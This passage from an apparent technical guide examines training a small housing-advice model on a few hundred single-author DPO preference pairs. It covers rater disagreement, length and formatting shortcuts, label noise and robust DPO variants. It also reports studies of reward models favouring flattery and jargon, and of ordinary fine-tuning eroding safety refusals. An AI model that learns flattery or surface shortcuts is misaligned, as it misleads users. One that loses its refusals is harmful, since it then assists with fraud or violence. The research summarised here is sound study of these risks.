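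The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and rated 332 of the 360 answers 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the model didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

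Preference pairs would hide some of this disagreement. A rater who marks every answer two points lower counts as disagreeing under the measure, but would still prefer the same answer in each pair. The disagreement would reappear whenever only one answer in a pair included the reminder. The strict psychiatrist would probably choose that answer every time, while the other might choose the one with the warmer tone.

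More specific criteria may produce better agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria that clinicians helped to write for judging answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who applied them reached substantial agreement, which shows that people can apply the criteria consistently. But those raters weren't clinical experts, so the result doesn't show that psychiatrists would all accept the criteria.

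There seem to be no comparable figures for housing advisers. If they differ even half as much as the psychiatrists, one person's choices are a poor substitute for the profession's, because the error goes the same way every time. Suppose 60% of advisers prefer a short answer to a routine question, but the developer prefers a long one. If 100 of the training pairs depend on this preference, the developer will choose the long answer in all 100. If a different adviser had judged each pair, about 60 would have chosen the short answer, and the best fit would be a mild preference for brevity. Unlike accidental mislabelling, which tends to scatter across the dataset, a personal taste doesn't average out however many pairs the same person writes.

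### Questions the author didn't think of

A blind spot in the questions is harder to find than a bias in the answers, because the missing questions aren't in the dataset. The developer of the tenants' model can reread the 300 answers and notice that they are all long, but rereading the questions won't reveal that none came from a student in a hall of residence, a tenant who writes English as a second language, or someone who mentions in passing that they are afraid of their landlord.

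There is little direct evidence on what such gaps do in small, self-written datasets, and the closest evidence comes from large ones. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language, and notes that little is known about who annotates most reward datasets. In the OpenBookQA results, the model did much worse on questions from workers it hadn't seen in training, although all the workers followed the same instructions. A missing instruction in the training prompts was enough to make the customer-service agent described earlier perform worse in use.

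Writing more pairs doesn't reliably fill a gap of this kind, because a developer who doesn't think of lodgers can write 600 questions and still leave them out. By contrast, if lodgers make up 5% of the people who will use the adviser, a random sample of 60 real questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one from a lodger (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 60).

The model will still answer a lodger's question. It may answer well using its earlier training, or it may apply a habit from the pairs that doesn't fit. A model that has learned to send every tenant to the access clause in their agreement could give the same advice to a lodger who has no written agreement.

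### A rule that scores 90%

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 90% of the tenants' pairs. This could easily happen, because careful answers take more words and few people want to write long bad ones. Always picking the longer answer would then be correct for 90% of the pairs, with no knowledge of housing law required. This rule would score about as well on held-out pairs written by the same person.

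The rule can also cut the loss by more than half. If the model gives the longer answer a margin of 2.2 in every pair, which corresponds to a probability of 90%, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for features that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points or a closing referral. If a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected answers have the feature, then someone who sees only the feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

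$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

A guess based on the feature is informed when only one answer has it and random otherwise. If 70% of the tenants' chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones end with a referral, the guess is right 75% of the time. The formula assumes that the two answers were written independently, so it doesn't fit a rejected answer that is a light edit of the chosen one.

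Averages over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut. Suppose that 80% of the chosen answers about repairs contain a list, compared with 20% of the rejected ones, and that these figures are reversed for emergencies. With equal numbers of pairs on each topic, lists are equally common in chosen and rejected answers overall, so the formula gives an accuracy of 50%. But a model can easily tell a repair from an emergency, and within each topic the accuracy is 80%. Developers can find such shortcuts by checking their pairs within each topic as well as overall.

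### Evidence that models learn the shortcut

The datasets in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* are the closest large-scale equivalent to a dataset with one author. In each, one language model wrote all the chosen answers and a smaller model from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The larger model generally wrote better answers, so the preference labels were mostly right, but the chosen and rejected answers also differed in style because each model had its own. The same difference in style arises when a developer writes the chosen answers and lets a model write the rejected ones.

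Length often predicted which answer was chosen. The chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time with two pairs of Qwen models and 87% with a pair of Gemma models, compared with 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and used another model as the judge. Formatting was also predictive. A simple classifier used only 11 formatting features, such as bold type, in answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

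Models trained on these single-pair datasets separated chosen from rejected answers about 27% more accurately than models trained on the mixed dataset, but did worse on benchmarks. For one model with a billion parameters, the mixed data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average. Training used a version of DPO that adjusts for length, but this didn't solve the problem.

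These results don't prove that style caused the difference, because the mixed dataset also used a judge. A further test removed the judge and used answers from nine models. Average scores were higher than the single-pair results for three of the four models tested, though they remained well below the scores with the judge. All the runs used far more pairs than a small team would have. A model trained on 250 pairs has fewer chances to learn a habit, but also fewer examples that could correct it.

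Other evidence comes from reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Preference models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the list in only 65.5% of the pairs where just one answer had a list.

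A small bias is enough to produce this apparently large exaggeration, because when two answers differ only in format, even a slight bonus for lists decides the result. People in these tests also tended to like the lists, and the models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases. Jargon and vagueness are more serious, because the models' choices on those differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

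Very few pairs may be enough to create such a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% biased data to a balanced dataset gave reward models a strong preference for certain formats, which language models then exploited during training. In the tenants' training set, 1% would be two or three pairs. The experiment used a larger dataset, so its 1% was presumably many more examples, and the result doesn't show that two or three would be enough.

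The Stanford student project *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025) gives a small example of a model picking up tone. The students had a model write chosen answers in an authoritative, flattering or persuasive tone, kept the original rejected answers, and ran DPO for 100 updates on a model with half a billion parameters. Before DPO, this model won 82% of comparisons with its untrained version. Afterwards, the authoritative version won 54% and the flattering one 26%. The size of the drop means little, because the comparison used only 50 prompts and the students had set β very low, at 0.0075. But the flattering version had clearly learned the tone at the expense of the answer, since it often praised the user instead of answering.

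### Why more pairs don't help, and what might

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result, from earlier work led by Moya, that writing more pairs doesn't dilute such a habit if the new pairs come from the same source. In a simplified model, DPO relies on an irrelevant feature either because it is more common in the chosen answers or because it accompanies something that does matter, as when an answer is longer because it asks where the tenant lives. Both are properties of how the author writes, so they remain however many pairs the author adds. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that a model learns the first kind of reliance from the first update, so a short run doesn't avoid it.

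Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the average loss for a tie with margin $m$ is

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss over the two orders of a pair is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is 0. If the model favours the longer answer by a margin of 2, the average loss is 1.127, and training reduces the margin. For the landlord question, the developer could pair the chosen answer with a version that gives the same advice in half the words, and include the pair once in each order.

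They tested this by training a model of about a billion parameters with LoRA and DPO. In the training pairs, the chosen answer was always the safer one and usually had more emojis, whereas in the test the safer answer usually had fewer. The model picked the safer answer 68.4% of the time with 500 ties selected for having the widest margins, compared with 59.3% with 500 ties selected at random. Even 68.4% shows that the emojis had a strong influence, and the tenants' whole dataset has fewer than 500 pairs.

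Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a stronger correction, adding pairs in which the artificially inflated answer was the rejected one and fine-tuning reward models on them. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on a general test stayed about the same. This correction was also only partial, and it could teach a model to penalize length or lists even where they are useful.

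### Judging by the right differences

All these shortcuts are possible because a preference pair records which answer was preferred but not why. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to give reasons for its verdicts. The model lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material, like factual accuracy, or immaterial, as length usually is. It then turns the material differences into criteria and applies them to both answers to reach a verdict. During training, it gets a reward only if the verdict is right, and the reward is larger when its reasons match a reference list.

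Chen and colleagues also trained a version rewarded for the verdict alone, to see what the reasons added. They started both versions from the same model and tested them on pairs where human annotators had agreed.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts without the right reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74.5% | 10.8% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 75.1% | 22.5% |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 77.7% | 4.6% |

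Training a model on verdicts alone barely improved its accuracy but doubled how often it reached the correct verdict without the right reasons. Another language model reconstructed the reasons that counted as right, so the exact rates depend on that reconstruction. DPO also learns only from which answer was preferred.

Chen and colleagues then used their judge, which they present as resistant to length shortcuts, to choose pairs for DPO. The trained model's win rate on a standard test rose from 33.5% to 47.1%, but only from 36.2% to 42.5% when the test controlled for length. So longer answers may account for roughly half of the improvement. A developer can't expect to avoid favoring longer answers just by knowing about the habit.

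### When a single voice is an advantage

A company may argue that a single author is the best way to get one consistent voice. The study of three psychiatrists partly supports this. Each had a coherent approach, which Jafari and colleagues describe as centred on safety, on keeping the person engaged, or on cultural context. Averaging their scores produced a standard that none of them held. A model trained on one psychiatrist's choices might at least behave in a way that one competent professional would defend.

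Written rules don't guarantee that people will label data the same way. Sarumi and colleagues distinguish datasets whose instructions discourage personal judgement from those whose instructions invite it. Agreement (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.25 to 0.35 for the three datasets that discouraged it, compared with 0.52 and 0.58 for the two that invited it. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that rules reduce agreement, but it suggests that several people can read the same rules differently. A single author avoids that problem but can still be inconsistent from one day to the next.

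The reply is strongest for choices where any competent adviser would accept either answer. The developer can decide whether the tenants' adviser writes "you could" or "I'd suggest", and whether it puts the next step first or last. The reply also holds when the author is applying an organisation's policy. If a tenants' charity wants every conversation about eviction to include its helpline number, a colleague's different taste is no reason to change the pairs.

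The argument that a single writer's preferences make the model consistent is weaker when those preferences affect what happens to the user. One adviser may tell tenants to stand up to a landlord, while another worries that the tenants will lose their homes. Consistent advice isn't necessarily good advice, and the tenant doesn't know that it reflects one person's tolerance for risk. The argument also doesn't justify blind spots, such as leaving out lodgers, because these are oversights rather than choices of style.

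Even when one person writes all the pairs, the model may not learn the voice that person had in mind. A developer writing answers for tenants may want a careful, plain voice, but if nearly every chosen answer is also long, a preference for long answers fits the pairs almost as well. To teach the voice itself, some chosen answers have to be short, and a few have to be shorter than the rejected answer, as when a tenant smells gas and needs to leave the building.

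## How much harm do wrong labels do in a set this small?

A wrong label marks the worse answer as chosen, which trains the model away from what the developer wanted. A few wrong labels scattered across the tenants' 300 pairs would probably do little damage, but the same number concentrated on a handful of topics could teach the model to prefer worse advice on those topics. Most published experiments used thousands of pairs, where correct labels outnumber wrong ones far more reliably than on a topic with five pairs.

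### Slips and hard questions

Some wrong labels are slips unrelated to the content of the pair. The tenants' developer might paste the two landlord answers into the wrong spreadsheet columns, making the advice to change the locks the chosen answer. Most noise experiments simulate this kind of slip. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes swapping the answers in each training pair independently, with a fixed probability between 0 and 30%.

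Other errors cluster on certain prompts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than simple ones, so the error rate varies by prompt. The harm an error does also varies. If two answers are about equally good, it hardly matters which one the developer marks as better. But on a hard question, such as whether a tenant may withhold rent until the landlord makes repairs, one answer can be far better than the other, and the developer may not be able to tell which.

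In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate wrong labels from ambiguous pairs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. A negative average means that the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, despite being trained on the opposite label. They then used GPT-4 to label a separate set of pairs and compared its labels with the original ones.

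| Average reward gap | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| The 500 pairs with the largest gap | 95.6% |
| Pairs with a gap near zero | 54.4% |
| The 500 pairs with the most negative gap | 16.4% |

Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the training data. The models trained on pairs with negative gaps did worse than guessing, and those trained on pairs with gaps near zero did about as well as guessing. When they reversed the labels in the most negative fifth of the data, those pairs became useful. Wrong labels therefore make a reward model worse, while ambiguous pairs mostly have little effect. The tenants' developer can't copy this method, because ten reward models trained on 250 pairs would probably be too inaccurate to check the labels.

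### How common are wrong labels?

Published estimates of noise in preference data vary widely. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite studies that put it at 20% to 40%, whether people or language models gave the verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5% to 20% for most real annotation. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets.

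| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These figures measure how predictable the labels are as much as how many are wrong. If half of a dataset's labels were wrong, the labels would carry no information, so many of those flagged in SHP are presumably correct but hard for the classifier to predict. For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues used ten reward models and identified about 25% of the training pairs as doubtful, compared with the 39% flagged by Cleanlab.

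Agreement between annotators gives another estimate of the error rate. If two annotators err independently at rate ε, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. The true rate is probably lower, because much of the disagreement between annotators is reasonable.

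A developer who deliberately writes one good answer and one bad one should mislabel far fewer pairs than a paid annotator comparing two unfamiliar texts. A 20% error rate is therefore a pessimistic assumption for the tenants' dataset as a whole, though not for its hardest questions.

### Reward models tolerate many reversed labels

In the most reassuring experiments, reward models still ranked most answers correctly after researchers reversed labels at random. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* with four datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and concluded that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are reversed.

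But by their own figures, models trained with 30% of the labels reversed kept only between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right, so even a modest loss of accuracy can remove much of what a model has learned. For example, a model that was right on 70% of pairs and keeps 90% of that accuracy is right on 63%, so it has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

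Random reversals mainly make a reward model less confident. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, and a share ε of the labels are then reversed. With enough data, the model learns to predict

$$p_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

When 30% of the labels are reversed, a 90% preference becomes 66%. Reversed labels move the prediction towards 50%, but the ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Shen and colleagues saw this shift towards 50% in all their models. On UltraFeedback, it improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The average calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% reversed, presumably because the original models were overconfident.

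*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller dataset of 8,677 training examples. Annotators had rated each pair of answers on a seven-level scale, from much worse to much better. The researchers replaced some of the ratings with random ones, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on two benchmarks. A random rating has a three-in-seven chance of reversing the preference and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie, so replacing 25% of the ratings reverses only about 11% of the preferences.

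| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed (approximate) | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may not be due to noise at all. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested moving ratings up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference, and RewardBench scores in those runs ranged from 0.808 to 0.846. The decline at 50% is clearer, though it varied by category. The safety score fell from 0.897 to 0.878, while the reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619.

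Aouad and colleagues did the runs with the most wrong labels of a realistic kind. They drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. Under this model, the chance of a wrong label is 48% for a pair with a reward gap of 0.1 and 5% for a pair with a gap of 3, so most errors fell on pairs where the choice mattered little. The gain still followed the same square-root-logarithmic curve, though less closely. For the smallest model, the curve explained 95.1% of the variation, down from 99.2%.

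That result is about the shape of the curve, so the gain at any given size may still have been smaller. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more samples for the errors in noisy data to average out.

### Reversed labels and DPO

Experiments with DPO show larger drops in performance, but the scores aren't directly comparable because they measure the quality of written answers rather than ranking accuracy. Liang and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of the labels in public datasets and trained two 7-billion-parameter models. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with an older OpenAI model's answers for general instructions, and with the dataset's chosen summaries for summarisation.

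| Model and task | Win rate, no added noise | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, general instructions | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral, summaries | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama 2, general instructions | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 2, summaries | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

The damage depended heavily on the task. Liang and colleagues suggest that summarisation is more sensitive to wrong labels because it is more objective than conversation. Extra training passes also increased the damage. With 20% of the labels reversed, Mistral's win rate on summaries fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three.

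Random reversals hurt DPO partly because a pair's influence, one minus σ(margin), is largest when the model prefers the answer labelled as worse. Once the model has learned to prefer careful answers by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has an influence of 0.12. A reversed pair has a margin of −2 and an influence of 0.88, more than seven times as much. A reversed pair's influence therefore grows as the model learns the intended preference.

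Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, ran a smaller test with 10,000 pairs. They trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and then reversed 40% of the labels. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. After 1,000 updates, DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the noisy ones, though the noisy run fell as low as 0.72 during training. So DPO can still learn a simple preference, such as one for positive reviews, when 40% of the labels are wrong, provided that it has thousands of pairs to learn from.

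### Five pairs on a topic

Suppose every label in the tenants' dataset has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of a topic's five labels are wrong is

$$10\,(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5\,(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

So on average, the model would learn the opposite of what the developer meant on three or four of the 60 topics. A dataset with 25 pairs per topic would almost never have this problem.

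| Share of labels reversed | Wrong majority among 5 pairs | Topics affected out of 60 | Wrong majority among 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.07 | Practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.5 | Practically 0 |
| 20% | 5.8% | 3.5 | 0.04% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 9.8 | 1.7% |

Holding out pairs for testing weakens the vote further. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a topic with four training pairs has a wrong majority 2.7% of the time and an even split another 15% of the time.

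The calculation assumes that a simple majority of the labels on a topic decides what the model learns about it, and that the model learns nothing about one topic from pairs on another. The second assumption is wrong for habits that run through the whole dataset. If all 300 pairs bear on whether the model asks where the tenant lives, and 60 are labelled wrongly, the model should still learn to ask from the other 240. The assumption is more realistic for a point that arises on only one topic, such as what to do about a missing deposit. Only the model's earlier training can make up for wrong labels on such a point.

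Whether wrong labels cluster in a few topics matters more than their overall rate. If 15 of 300 labels (5%) are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, the chance that at least one topic has a wrong majority is about 7%. If all the errors instead come from six hard topics on which the developer is right only half the time, there are still 15 wrong labels on average, but each of those topics has a 50% chance of a wrong majority. The model would then learn the wrong preference on about three topics.

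Wrong labels also make the rest of the data less useful. Chowdhury and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a method that corrects for random reversals needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels reversed. At 20%, that is 2.8 times as many, so the developer's 250 training pairs would be about as useful as 90 clean ones. The same proportional loss matters much less to a company with 100,000 pairs.

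### Two corrections to the loss

Researchers have proposed two simple changes to the DPO loss for noisy labels. Let $L(y_w, y_l)$ be the usual loss for a pair, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ the loss for the same pair with the answers swapped. Label-smoothed DPO, also known as conservative DPO, mixes the two:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)$$

Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the swapped loss and rescales the result:

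$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a noise rate of 0.2, label smoothing gives a weight of 0.8 to the loss for the label as given and 0.2 to the loss for the flipped label, while robust DPO uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The negative weight cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average. For example, if the correct answer in a pair leads by a margin of 1, the ordinary loss with a correct label is 0.313. The robust loss is −0.020 if the label is right and 1.647 if it is wrong. Since 80% of labels are right and 20% are wrong, the robust loss averages 0.313, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

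That balance holds only over many pairs. On any single pair, robust DPO pushes the model harder than ordinary DPO does toward whichever response is labeled as preferred, even if the label is reversed. Robust DPO would therefore do more harm than ordinary DPO on a topic with three wrong labels out of five, because the correct labels that should balance the errors are on other topics.

The two corrections also treat large margins in opposite ways. The table shows how strongly a pair pushes up its own margin at a noise rate of 0.2.

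| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 |
| 1.39 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.193 | 0.340 |

Label smoothing stops widening a pair's margin at 1.39 and narrows it if it grows further, so every pair has a finite target, as in IPO. With robust DPO, the push to widen the margin never falls below 0.333, however wide the margin is. Over repeated passes through 250 pairs, this could make overfitting worse than in ordinary DPO. The film-review experiment hardly tested this danger because it ran for about one and a half passes over 10,000 pairs.

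### Do the corrections work?

The published results differ by training method. In the film-review experiment, with noise added to the labels, robust DPO scored 0.99, as high as DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and label-smoothed DPO 0.83. The ranking was the same on the Anthropic dataset with no added noise. Robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and label-smoothed DPO by 39.2%.

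Liang and colleagues found that neither robust DPO nor label smoothing helps consistently. Without added noise, robust DPO was slightly worse than ordinary DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset they tested. With 20% of the labels reversed, it was better in the three combinations with Llama 2 and worse in the three with Mistral. With 40% reversed, it was better in all six. The effects of label smoothing varied more. It raised Llama 2's win rate on summaries from 35.2% to 43.0% with 40% of labels reversed, but lowered Mistral's on general instructions from 82.7% to 58.9%.

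Wang and colleagues recommend label smoothing for reward models. They found it useful even on the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences, where ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model learned surface patterns. This suggests that smoothing may help a small project by limiting overconfidence, even when few labels are wrong. They also tried traditional methods for handling noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences, because those methods assume the same error rate for every example.

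Liang and colleagues' own method, ROPO, doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's preferences, removes the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, and replaces some of them with new pairs that include answers from the model. With 40% of the labels reversed, Llama 2 trained this way won 79.2% of the comparisons on summaries. With no added noise, it won 78.8%, against 56.8% for DPO. Much of ROPO's advantage therefore has little to do with the reversed labels.

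Removing high-loss pairs is risky in a small dataset. In one test, 60% of the pairs with the highest loss had reversed labels, and the other 40% were sound. At that rate, if the tenants' developer removed 50 of the 250 training pairs, 20 of those removed would be correct. These could easily be the most valuable pairs, such as the few in which a short answer beats a long one.

Newer methods do better in some tests, but they may need more training than a small project can provide. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares several methods on UltraFeedback, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and LoRA. After two passes over the data, ordinary DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 50.0% to 34.5% as the share of reversed labels rose. PLC-DPO, which is designed to correct doubtful labels during training, stayed at about 54%. But after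 only one pass, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Even one pass over UltraFeedback uses far more pairs than the tenants' developer has.

Both simple corrections also depend on the noise rate, ε. The derivation of robust DPO assumes that this rate is known, and in the film-review experiment the researchers had set it themselves. For real data, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out preferences. With 50 held-out pairs, some of which may also be mislabeled, chance variation would hide the difference between a rate of 0.1 and one of 0.2.

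Other methods use a small set of carefully checked pairs to learn which of the rest to trust. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes preparing a set of 256 checked pairs for one of its comparisons. The researchers reversed a label when three language models all judged it wrong. The tenants' developer would need the entire training set to make a trusted set of that size.

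### Labelling the pairs twice

If one person labels each pair only once, the developer can't estimate the noise rate because there are no second labels to compare with the first. The developer can get them by waiting a few weeks, hiding the original labels, shuffling the order of the pairs and of the two answers within each pair, and judging them again. None of the noise experiments above tested this method, so the argument for it is based on simple probability.

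If slips are independent and happen at a rate ε on both occasions, the two verdicts will differ on a share $d = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the pairs. Solving for the slip rate gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

Suppose the developer rejudges one pair from each topic and changes their mind on 6 of the 60. Then $d$ is 10%, and the estimated slip rate is about 5%. But with so few pairs, any rate between about 2% and 12% is plausible. Rejudging all 300 would narrow the range and show which pairs need attention.

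When two verdicts on the same pair differ, the developer can't tell from the difference alone which one was right. If they reread the pair and see an obvious mistake, they can correct the label. If they still can't decide, the answers may be equally good, and rewriting or removing the pair is better than guessing again. Several changed verdicts on one topic suggest that the errors cluster there, which an average over the whole dataset would hide.

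The second pass misses any error that the developer repeats. Even if the errors in each pass were independent and occurred at a rate of 20%, both verdicts would be wrong on 4% of the pairs, or 12 out of 300. In practice the verdicts aren't independent, because the developer wrote one answer to be bad and will often recognise it weeks later. The check therefore mostly catches swapped columns and similar accidents. A developer who wrongly believes that a text message can never count as notice will choose the same wrong answer both times, and the agreement will make the label seem more reliable than it is.

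## Does training on a narrow domain weaken general safety behaviour?

Even if every label in the tenants' dataset is correct, training can change behaviour that none of the pairs cover. The model the developer downloads will refuse most requests for help with fraud or violence. After training on harmless questions about deposits and repairs, it may comply with some of the requests it used to refuse.

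Researchers test for weakened safety behaviour by giving the trained model a list of harmful requests. Most report the share of requests that get an unsafe answer, called harmful compliance or, in many papers, the attack success rate. Others count every answer that isn't a refusal, including harmless nonsense.

The tenants' developer may train the model twice, first with SFT on the chosen answers and then with DPO on the pairs. Many experiments show that SFT on harmless data can weaken refusals, though the effect ranges from none to near-total collapse. There is much less evidence on DPO, and no published study seems to have tested it on a few hundred ordinary pairs from a single domain.

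### Losses after supervised fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used DPO to train Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, until it complied with none of the harmful requests on a standard list. They then ran SFT on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to 66.96%, and with 5,000 examples it reached 67.88%.

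Fifty times as much data added less than one percentage point, so a dataset isn't safe just because it is small. In this test, DPO supplied the safety training and SFT on general instructions undid it, so DPO on domain pairs was not tested. The result is relevant to the developer's SFT stage, and it suggests that refusals learned through DPO are no more durable than those learned in other ways.

The table shows harmful compliance for other models that Guo and colleagues trained on Alpaca, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA. Two of these models had first been through SFT on extra refusals.

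| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

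With full fine-tuning, 100 examples caused most of the loss of safety. LoRA did far less harm with 100 examples, and the two models without extra refusals became slightly safer. The number of examples mattered much more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

The runs that updated all the weights each made five passes over the data. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would score 25%, so a developer would probably notice that something had gone wrong. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice because Llama still scored 65.3% but complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

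Alpaca covers many topics, so it doesn't show the effect of training on a single domain. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three models on seven separate tasks, including a set of 9,216 medical exam questions. After the medical training, Llama 3 complied with 14.9% of harmful requests across three lists, Qwen2.5 with 17.5% and Mistral with 74.6%. The original models had complied with 12.8%, 9.5% and 65.5% of the requests on one of those lists. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest a moderate loss of safety.

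These results came from the higher of two learning rates. Raising the rate tenfold made the safety losses much larger for all three models on most tasks, and it usually improved task accuracy. A developer who chooses the learning rate by domain accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose one that weakens safety more.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) also found moderate safety losses. The study used LoRA to train three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on 9,502 to 15,000 examples of healthcare, legal or financial data. The test gave each model 200 harmful requests and counted the responses that didn't contain a refusal phrase. TinyLlama answered every request before training, so the test couldn't show a loss for that model.

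| Model | Before | After healthcare | After legal | After finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Legal training weakened safety only slightly, while healthcare training weakened it the most in both models. This isn't evidence that medical text is especially dangerous, because the datasets also differed in format and length.

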